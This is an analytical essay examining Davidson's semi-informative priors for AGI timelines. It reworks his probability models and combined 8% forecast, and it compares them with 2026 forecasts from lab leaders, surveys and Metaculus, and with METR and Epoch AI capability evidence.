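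Even enormous growth in research has only a moderate effect because Davidson's model counts percentage increases in cumulative research. Each tenfold increase counts as about 55 years of typical research, whether it takes a decade or a month. Someone who thinks AGI needs at most ten or a hundred times the research done so far should find these probabilities much too low.

The forecasts in the last two rows are also partly circular. Effective effort can't grow tenfold every year for a decade unless AI systems do nearly everything that human researchers do, and such systems would be close to AGI by Davidson's definition. Human headcount is a less circular measure, since people can join a field that is making no progress. Growth in AI labour is itself a measure of AI progress, which the isolated forecaster is not supposed to use as evidence.

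### What an "effective researcher" would have to mean

A forecaster who still wants to include AI labour needs a unit for it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes one. AI gives a fourfold *serial labour acceleration* if a company would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose it all and have its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, in every hour. Having four times as many staff is different because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson counts ten people working for one year as ten researcher-years. On that scale, one researcher accelerated tenfold should count as more than ten people, and the forecaster would have to estimate how many more.

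The unit also has to measure valuable research rather than speed. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work and asked about value and speed separately, because people may use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Self-reports are unreliable for both. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Repeated randomised trials with a fixed set of tasks and one old model as the baseline would give results that are comparable from year to year. The tasks would have to include choosing experiments as well as coding them.

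Forecasters would need figures for computing power too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they allocate their computing power. Together these figures could show whether experiments are keeping up with labour. But forecasters would need the same figures from other companies and from universities, or they would be applying one laboratory's acceleration to the whole field.

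The hardest part is extending the series back to 1956, since the forecast depends on comparing future effort with all past effort. Compilers, search engines and free software libraries also made researchers more productive, and a researcher in 2015 could do in an afternoon what might have taken months in 1960. Counting the help from AI agents but not from these earlier tools would make past effort look too small and the acceleration too sharp. The 4.3% growth rate for typical fields needs the same correction, because chemists and engineers got better tools too.

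## Does it matter that AGI is not the result of repeated independent attempts?

Davidson's model gives every trial the same unknown chance of producing AGI. But research builds on earlier results, so a field usually has almost no chance of reaching an ambitious goal in its first few years and a better chance once the groundwork exists. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the model implies that someone in 1956 should have thought AGI slightly more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970.

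In an online discussion of the model, two people debated this question using the light bulb as an example. The critic said that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing one. By the early 19th century Humphry Davy could make an expensive, short-lived electric light, and Edison's cheap and durable bulb came nearly a hundred years after the first prototypes. In the critic's view, the chance of success was close to zero for most of history and then rose steeply as the prerequisites became available.

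The other person pointed to Edison's search for a filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, each with about the same small chance of working, and would have finished much sooner if he had tried carbonised cotton first. The critic answered that this search was only the last short stretch of a long history. The critic seems right. A constant chance of success describes the filament search quite well, but Davidson applies it to all AI research since 1956.

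### A threshold at an unknown date

Davidson's fullest reply to this objection is in his response to Hájek and Strasser's review. The report itself gives three shorter answers.

The simplest adjustment is to start counting later. Someone who thinks AI research had no chance of producing AGI in its first ten years can start from 1966, which raises the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.3%. Davidson admits that this is crude, because the chance wouldn't have jumped suddenly from zero in 1966.

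Another answer is that the forecast doesn't need the trials. Suppose the critic is completely right, and AGI will arrive in the year when the last prerequisite is in place and could not have arrived earlier. A forecaster who doesn't know which year that is still has to spread their belief over the possible years. If they give the nth year after 1956 a probability of

299/((298 + n)(299 + n))

then their forecast is the same as Davidson's central one for every date. Each year without AGI rules out one possible threshold, and the remaining probabilities rise in proportion. The chance of AGI by 2036 is again 4.2%, though nobody has assumed a constant chance of anything.

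The objection removes the reason for choosing this particular curve, though it doesn't refute the forecast. Davidson accepts that without independent trials his family of curves is "unmotivated", so he has to show that other reasonable curves give similar answers.

### Several achievements instead of one

Davidson's remaining answer is to change the model to reflect that AGI may require several separate achievements, such as human-level vision, planning and social skills, or the automation of teaching, driving and consulting. He forecasts each achievement in the usual way and multiplies the probabilities, as one would to estimate the chance that by 2036 people will have found a unified theory of physics, put a person on Mars and put up a building over a kilometre tall.

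Under the update formula with one virtual success, an achievement with a first-trial probability of 1/N has probability n/(N − 1 + n) of being complete within n years. The chance that k independent achievements are all complete is this fraction to the power k. Adding achievements without changing N would make AGI harder, so Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25% to isolate the effect on the shape of the curve. With two achievements, each then needs a 50% chance within 100 years, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/100. The first-trial probability rises to about 1/60 with three achievements and about 1/17 with ten.

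| Achievements needed | AGI in first 10 years | In first 50 years | In first 100 years | By 2036, if none by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 14% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 11% | 25% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.0002% | 6% | 25% | 6.9% |

The figures in the last column are Davidson's, and the early figures follow from the formula. Requiring more achievements removes nearly all the probability from the first decades, as the critic wanted. But the total for the century is fixed, so that probability must move to later decades, including the current one, which is why a more realistic model raises the forecast.

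Davidson also simulated a model in which the steps must happen in order, with at most one completed per year and each of unknown difficulty. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stays low for longer than in the original model, overtakes it after about fifty years, and is then less than twice as high, according to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition.

### Why the number of steps makes so little difference

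Neither model includes any information about how many steps remain. Each year the forecaster learns only that AGI hasn't arrived, which could mean that every step remains or that only one does.

In the case with two achievements, each has a 39% chance of being complete after 64 years. If they aren't both complete, there is a 56% chance that one remains and a 44% chance that both do. The chance of finishing what remains by 2036 is 8.9% if it is one achievement and 0.8% if it is both. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the 5.4% in the table, nearly all of it from the possibility that only one remains. With a hundred achievements, the forecaster expects only two or three to be left by the end of 2020.

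Someone who knew which case was true would therefore make a very different forecast. Davidson works this out using Laplace's rule, with a first-trial probability of 50% for each achievement and 64 failed years:

| Achievements known to remain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Each added achievement cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about a fifth of its previous value. The chance by 2120 falls more slowly because there is time to finish even hard tasks. Davidson leaves these figures out of his main forecast because his isolated forecaster can't judge the state of AI, and so can't say that three achievements remain.

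### How much depends on independence

The steep fall from 20% to 0.8% depends on the achievements being independent, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Davidson notes that the probability would still be 0.8% if AGI had needed a thousand achievements and researchers had already completed 997 of them. In his model, those 997 successes are no evidence about whether the last three will succeed.

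Suppose instead that all thousand had the same yearly chance of success. Completing 997 of them in 64 years would suggest a chance of nearly 9% a year each, and the chance of finishing the other three by 2036 would be about 45%. (This is a rough estimate, and the last three could well be the hardest.)

A single breakthrough might also complete several achievements together. If one obstacle holds up all three, the chance of completing them by 2036 goes back to 20%. If one takes Laplace's rule at face value, the record even favours a common obstacle. Under the rule, one achievement had a 1 in 65 chance of remaining incomplete until the end of 2020, but three independent achievements had only about a 1 in 275,000 chance of all remaining incomplete. Someone who had thought a common obstacle and independent achievements equally likely should now be almost certain that there is a common obstacle.

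Forecasters can make almost any project look improbable by dividing it into many stages and multiplying the stages' probabilities. The method is sound if each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, because it then includes what forecasters would learn from those successes. Davidson instead treats the achievements as independent. He calls this assumption fairly unrealistic, but points out that it only needs to hold roughly for two of the achievements for his conjunctive model to be better than the original.

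### A known number of steps

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, suggested instead modeling a sequence with an *Erlang distribution*, which describes how long it takes to complete a fixed number of steps, one after another, when each step has the same known chance of being finished in any year. If there are three steps that take an average of thirty years each, the whole sequence takes ninety years on average and is very unlikely to finish early.

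If we again set the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%, an Erlang distribution gives about a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, whether we assume three steps or ten. That is close to Davidson's figure for a hundred achievements. But a single Erlang distribution is flawed over longer periods because it keeps the assumed difficulty of each step fixed, even after ten thousand years of failure. As years pass without success, it becomes likely that only the last step remains, so the yearly chance of AGI rises towards the chance of completing one step and never falls.

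Benson-Tilsen therefore proposed a mixture of Erlang distributions with different numbers of steps. A long period without AGI then makes the versions with more steps more likely. If the mixture also allows for slower steps, it makes those more likely too, much as it lowers the estimated chance of success in Davidson's model.

The proposal also stretches or compresses time according to how many people are doing original research. Suppose each remaining step would take thirty years on average at the present level of original research. The table gives the chance of finishing within ten years:

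| Steps remaining | Original research stays constant | Original research grows by 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.2% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Benson-Tilsen described the model in a sentence, never built it, and gave a median of around 2075 as a rough guess.

The word "original" is deliberate, because Benson-Tilsen thinks that AGI needs several deep ideas, each of which depends on earlier ones, and that most new researchers apply or scale up existing ideas. If so, the workforce could grow by 11% a year while the number of researchers who have deep ideas hardly grows, and the first column would be closer to the truth. This is a serious problem for any forecast based on headcount, although nobody has a good way to count those researchers separately.

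Joseph Halpern, the computer scientist among Davidson's reviewers, was also more concerned about sequences of achievements than about separate ones. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster has to recalculate the inputs after each one. He noted that other events could also change the chance of success, such as a government being hostile to AI research, or a country attacking another because it seems about to build AGI first. He thought the report gave such changes too little attention.

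### When there is an upper limit

All of Davidson's curves have long tails, so they suit only someone who can't name a point by which AGI will almost certainly exist.

Davidson's example is a forecaster who is sure that AGI needs a training run of at least 10^20 operations and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial, his model gives AGI a better than 50% chance by 10^23. It is odd to believe this just because one is 90% confident in a limit seventeen factors of ten higher. With one virtual success, the model has to put most of the probability near the start to leave only 10% beyond 10^40. Raising the confidence from 90% to 95% makes this worse, since the chance of success in the first tenfold increase rises from about 31% to 49%.

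A *log-uniform distribution*, like the one Davidson used for computing power up to evolution's total, avoids the problem by giving every tenfold range between the two limits the same probability. A normal distribution over time would also reflect a limit, but its tail falls so fast that after 500 years of failure, the forecaster would grow more confident of success every year.

The same method works for research. Suppose someone is certain that AGI needs no more than a thousand times the researcher-years completed by the end of 2026, but has no idea where in that range the requirement lies. If the total grew 11% a year, it would be 2.8 times as large by the end of 2036. That covers 15% of the range on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of AGI by then is 15%, compared with 5% in Davidson's model. With an upper limit of a million times, the chance would be about 8%.

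However, it's hard to see what would justify such a limit for research. For computing power, one can at least argue that enough to repeat evolution would suffice. But we would need to understand the problem to know that a certain number of researchers would be certain to succeed, and these forecasts are meant to work without that understanding.

### Is the difference less than a factor of 2?

Davidson claims that using another reasonable distribution would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of 2, as long as the forecaster keeps the same views about the difficulty of AGI, the evidence from past failures and the growth in effort. He tests this partly by comparing his curve with two that fall more slowly. One is a geometric distribution, in which the chance of success in each new trial stays the same no matter how many have failed. In the other, a forecaster in 1956 would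 give every year the same probability of being the one when AGI arrives.

| First-trial probability | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's curve | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Geometric | 1.6% | 5.2% | 15% |
| Equal probability each year | 1.6% | 5.3% | 16% |

The agreement at 1/1000 and 1/300 is almost guaranteed. If the first year has a probability of 1/300 and the curve is nearly flat for eighty years, the probabilities for sixteen of those years must add up to about 5%.

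Curves that rise first are a harder test, and their results depend on what the forecaster holds fixed. Davidson holds fixed the chance of AGI in the first 100 years, but he also used a 50-year period when choosing his first-trial probability. The next table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 if it needs 100 independent achievements. The 100-year row is Davidson's, and the 50- and 500-year rows are new calculations with his model.

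| What stays the same as in the original model | First-trial probability 1/1000 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Chance of AGI in first 50 years | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| Chance of AGI in first 100 years | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Chance of AGI in first 500 years | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Davidson writes that the increase is smaller if one fixes the first fifty years, but larger for the period up to 2036. The central forecast more than doubles, and the one that starts from 1/1000 rises fourfold.

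He discusses the 500-year version as a way to get a very low forecast. He argues against being confident in it because it makes success within a century almost impossible, and he thinks the record of other technologies doesn't support that. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the reference classes, so it can't show that the shape of the curve doesn't matter.

The claim therefore holds for a forecaster who has settled on a probability for the first century, sets no upper limit and has no idea how many steps remain. Davidson acknowledges that his argument isn't watertight and that he spent little time on distributions outside his framework. Hanson complains in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them. The fixed probability for the first century is a good example,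 since Davidson introduces it in an extension of the model and relies on it in an appendix to defend the whole framework.

### One probability or several?

Halpern called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen and its central estimate as reasonable as any other, but he wouldn't have bet money on that estimate. He thought looking for a better distribution was the wrong approach, because a single probability can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is completely unknown. Both get 50%. He would instead keep a set of distributions, give each a weight, and use them to choose an action without first averaging them.

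Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and gave an example of how the two approaches can differ. In his example, one of five equally weighted distributions implies that AGI is near, and the other four imply that it is far away. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Averaging the distributions gives investing an expected value of 0.6, so it is better not to invest.

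Halpern's preferred rule is to choose the action whose largest weighted *regret* is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved. Investing has a regret of 1 when AGI is far away, and not investing has a regret of 2 when it is near, so the rule favours investing. It would favour not investing if the one distribution on which AGI is near had less than half the weight of each of the others.

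## What do the combined forecasts say, and how do they compare with the evidence of 2026?

Davidson's central inputs give a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counts calendar years, 8% when he counts researchers and 15% when he counts computing power. His overall forecast, which combines these estimates and allows for the possibility that nobody can build AGI, is 8%. By late 2026, some leading AI researchers expected AGI within about three years.

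### How Davidson combines the rules

Davidson first weights each rule by how plausible it seems before considering the failures since 1956. He then adjusts the weights according to how well each rule predicted those failures.

Suppose one rule gave a 50% chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI, and another gave 25%. Since AGI didn't arrive by then, a forecaster who started with equal confidence in both should now think the first is twice as likely to be right, so their weights in the combined forecast become 2/3 and 1/3. If the first rule gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 and the second gives 10%, the combined forecast is 6%. Equal weights would have given 7%.

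Davidson at first thought this adjustment was optional, but he found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. He imagines someone who has never pressed a particular button. They give 50% to the possibility that each press has an even chance of making a sound, and 50% to the possibility that the button never makes one. With fixed weights, they give every press a 25% chance of making a sound, no matter how many silent presses came before. That implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But they also give 50% to the button never making a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be above 50%. The contradiction disappears if each silent press makes them less confident that the button works.

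The adjustment matters most when one of the rules is very optimistic. If a forecaster gives equal initial weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 per calendar year, keeping those weights fixed gives a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036. Updating the weights after 64 failures lowers the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7%, and the forecast to 5.4%.

### What if AGI is impossible?

All of Davidson's rules imply that AGI will eventually arrive if research effort keeps growing, so he gives some weight to AGI being impossible. He raises this weight to cover the case where AGI is possible but needs so many separate achievements that a century of work has almost no chance of producing it.

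Each year of failure raises the weight on AGI being impossible. Failure is stronger evidence of impossibility if the forecaster expected quick success, so a more optimistic starting point can produce a lower forecast. With a 20% initial weight on impossibility, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/10 gives 5.9%.

### Where the 8% comes from

This table shows Davidson's central forecast. The initial weights are his, and the other columns are a reconstruction from the formulas for each rule:

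| Rule | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by end of 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Computing power, converted from research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
| Computing power, compared with a human lifetime | 10% | 50% | 7% | 11% |
| Computing power, compared with evolution | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
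| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average is 7.4%. Davidson's own program gives 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. Adjusting the weights makes little difference here, since fixed weights would give 7.6%.

The comparison with evolution has a much larger effect. It starts with 15% of the weight but supplies almost two fifths of the final probability, because its late start date means very few failures count against it. Davidson admits that such biological comparisons depart somewhat from the spirit of his report. Without the three computing-power rules, the same calculation gives about 5%.

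He also made a low and a high version:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
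| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson calls the low and high versions quite extreme, because each combines cautious or bold assumptions about several inputs. He chose all the weights by intuition. The central figure for 2100 also assumes that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2036 and stays there for the rest of the century, a level that now looks too low.

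Someone who thinks the state of AI rules out AGI for the next few years can count those years as additional failures to develop AGI. Davidson did this for 2021 to 2025, and his probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. Extending the reconstruction to the end of 2026, with the largest training run at 10^26 operations, gives a little under 4%.

### Other forecasts have moved the other way

Epoch AI compared Davidson's forecast with others in 2023. Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* model estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its median date was 2052. The model bases the computation needed on biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative".

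Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasting for RAND, a policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026). They report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The median on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has to define AGI by tests that someone can check, which makes its definition easier to meet than many others.

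The heads of AI laboratories expect AGI sooner. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), the company launched an institute in September 2026 to consider what follows AGI, which it described as close. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years, Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). On November 25, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional estimate of 65% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

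| Forecast | Made in | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | Virtually any cognitive task, as well as any human and at no greater cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median 2052 |
| Cotra's update | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | Median 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
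| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, defined by checkable tests | Median about 2033 |
| Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

Differences in wording explain some of the disagreement. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later than for machines that outperform humans at every task. But wording can't explain why the surveys, Metaculus and Cotra all moved to earlier dates while Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4%. Davidson's method uses only the passing years and the growth in inputs, while the other forecasters could also consider what AI systems were doing. His probability of AGI by a fixed date therefore usually falls as time passes without AGI.

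### What reviewers think of the method

Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted each of five forecasting models. Davidson's model received an average weight of 28%, the highest of the outside views, while Cotra's received 50%. The staff disagreed a lot, with one person giving Davidson's model 50% and another giving it 8%.

Epoch AI says the outside views give later dates mainly because their long tails put a lot of probability on AGI taking several more centuries. It also found that people's personal judgements usually put AGI even earlier than the inside-view models did. This suggests that people were using information missing from all the models, most likely recent AI progress.

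Sarma and colleagues see Davidson's approach mainly as a check on other methods, which seems fair. Inside-view models may all be wrong for the same reason, for example if they all assume that larger training runs will keep producing better systems. A forecast based on the history of technology doesn't make that assumption.

However, they report that the method's central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century. Davidson's report doesn't support those dates. Even his high version gives only a 35% chance of AGI by 2100, so the median is after 2100 in all three versions.

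### Ignoring visible progress

Davidson's forecast does not take into account what AI systems can do. It would be exactly the same if the best systems in 2026 were still no better than the chess programs of the 1990s, as long as the field had just as many researchers and just as much computing power. This is the main criticism of the method, and it describes the method accurately.

Davidson answers that other evidence should change this starting point. He mentions the abilities of AI systems, expert surveys and economic trends. US income per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate for 150 years, which is some reason to doubt that a technology as disruptive as AGI is coming soon. But some models of the world economy predict much faster growth this century, which makes such a technology more plausible.

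In 2021 he counted the visible state of AI as evidence against AGI in the next few years, because AI was not close to doing things like being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. He was right that AGI wouldn't arrive in those years. Today many people would raise their probability of AGI based on the same kind of evidence, because AI systems now do a good deal of scientific research.

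Visible progress can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. The 2023 survey fits this pattern, since its forecast of 2047 was 24 years away, but Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts do not.

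Uneven abilities also make progress harder to interpret. A system that does better than people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

Recent forecasts that did use visible progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

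Superforecasters usually start from base rates, so their poor results are some evidence that outside views have worked badly for forecasting AI. This evidence is limited because the forecasts covered 18 months of progress rather than the arrival of AGI. If Todd's correction for company leaders also held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's estimate of two to three years would become two to nine years.

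A forecast about mathematics had a similar result. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous open problems, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues. Less than a year after the panel published its results, OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in September 2026. The panel's median expert expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", far short of what most people expect from AGI.

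### The evidence of 2026

METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the longest horizon of any public model had reached 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months between 2019 and 2025 to about 3.6 months now.

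If the faster trend continues, the horizon will reach about 330 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work, at the end of 2027, and a full working year in the autumn of 2028. These extrapolations are not METR's. They apply mostly to software tasks with checkable answers, and to a success rate of only 50%.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. But the better of the two models in the title averaged 82% of the employee standard, so the gap may close quickly.

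After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The available tests don't settle whether AGI has arrived, either. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

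AGI, as Davidson defines it, has not arrived. A system that met that definition would have reached Epoch AI's standard on at least some of its tasks. It therefore still makes sense to count 2026 as another year of failure to develop AGI.

### How strong would the evidence have to be?

If 2026 ends without AGI, Davidson's researcher-based rule gives about a 0.5% chance of AGI during 2027, or odds of about 1 to 190. Legg's 65% is odds of 65 to 35. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts from Davidson's figure needs evidence about 350 times as likely if AGI arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't to reach Legg's. Neither Davidson nor Legg has made this calculation.

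The comparison is a little unfair to Legg, because his Minimal AGI only has to do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do, while Davidson's AGI has to match even the best humans and cost no more. The weaker target should have a higher prior, but Davidson's method is little help in estimating how much higher. If the prior were ten times as high, the evidence would have to be only about 34 times as likely.

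The same calculation for other forecasts gives much smaller factors:

| Forecast to be reached | Researcher-based prior from the end of 2026 | How many times likelier the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|
| 65% by the end of 2027 (Legg) | 0.5% | 350 |
| 50% by the end of 2029 (roughly Hassabis) | 1.5% | 64 |
| 50% by the end of 2033 (Metaculus, early 2026) | 3.5% | 27 |
| 65% by the end of 2036 | 5.0% | 35 |
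| 50% by the end of 2047 (survey of 2023) | 9.9% | 9 |

Hassabis didn't give a probability, so the 50% is an assumption. The targets also differ, as before.

### Does such evidence exist?

A factor of 350 is not absurd. The chance of a 4–3 result might be 1 in 200 before a football match, but a single newspaper report afterwards is enough to make someone almost certain of it. Evidence about AGI is weaker because it is harder to say what we would see if AGI were not coming.

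Most signs that AGI is near are equally good signs that it will arrive a few years later. Suppose evidence like that of 2026 appears only when AGI is one, two, three, four or five years away, each with equal probability. Someone who sees this evidence should be certain of AGI by the end of 2031, but should give 2027 only a 20% chance. To reach 65% for 2027, they also need evidence that AGI will arrive in 2027 rather than 2028 or 2029.

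METR's time horizons don't provide evidence this strong. Even a system that completes two-month software tasks half the time would fall short of Davidson's AGI, so AGI in 2027 probably requires progress to speed up further. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes this more plausible, but Epoch AI's tests count against it. If those test results are half as likely if AGI arrives in 2027 as they are if it doesn't, the rest of the evidence has to be 700 times as likely instead of 350.

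The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Longer time horizons, higher benchmark scores and faster research partly result from the same improvement in AI systems, so multiplying by a separate factor for each would overstate their combined strength.

The case for AGI by 2036 is much better. Reaching a probability of 50% requires evidence that is about 19 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The evidence here is that AI systems can do a day or more of skilled software work and have solved a Millennium Prize Problem. A field more than ten years away from AGI might have such systems one time in twenty or less, which seems a reasonable estimate, although nobody can calculate it. There have been false alarms, such as the boom in *expert systems* in the 1980s, when companies and governments invested in programs that followed rules written by specialists,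 but those programs could do far less.

Hassabis and Legg may have better evidence than the public, since they can see systems that Google DeepMind has not released. They also have reasons to be optimistic. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the companies that invest the most in AI often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending and their predictions don't independently confirm each other.

### Would AGI in 2030 show that the prior was wrong?

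Suppose a disease affects one person in 190, and a test for it is 350 times as likely to be positive for someone who has the disease as for someone who doesn't. A patient who tests positive has about a 65% chance of having the disease. Even if the patient does turn out to have it, the doctor was right to estimate one in 190 before seeing the test result.

Likewise, AGI arriving in 2030 wouldn't show that 8% by 2036 was an unreasonable forecast for someone who knew only the number of years, researchers and computers. It would support higher priors, but not very strongly. Davidson's high version gave 18%, so AGI by 2036 would favour it over the central version by only a little more than two to one. A forecaster who gave 50% in 2021 because of what AI systems could already do was answering a different question, since Davidson's priors leave that evidence out.

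The analogy fails in an important way because nobody has counted how often fields achieve goals like AGI, as doctors can count how many people have a disease. So Davidson's prior could be wrong even for his isolated forecaster, and the arrival of AGI would add only one more case.

Davidson warned against using the 8% as a complete forecast. Doing so would have been a mistake, especially after 2021, as evidence from AI systems accumulated. But a reader who remembered only the headline number could easily have done it.

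### What the prior still contributes

The choice of prior matters less when the evidence is strong, but it still matters. If we ignore visible progress, first-trial probabilities of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 give AGI in 2027 a chance of about 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.9%. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 350 raises these to about 43%, 65% and 76%. People who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether AGI in 2027 is more likely than not.

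When the prior for a single year is low, a moderately impressive result should also change that year's forecast only a little. A result that is ten times as likely if AGI arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't raises the probability of arrival that year from 0.5% to about 5%.

The prior matters most if current progress stalls. Someone who gives a 60% chance that today's methods will lead to AGI by 2036 still needs a forecast for the other 40%, where extrapolating current trends no longer helps. If the workforce grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4.3% a year after that, Davidson's researcher-based rule gives about an 11% chance of AGI between 2037 and 2100. That is probably too low, because Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know how much progress the field had already made by 2026, even if it stalled afterwards.
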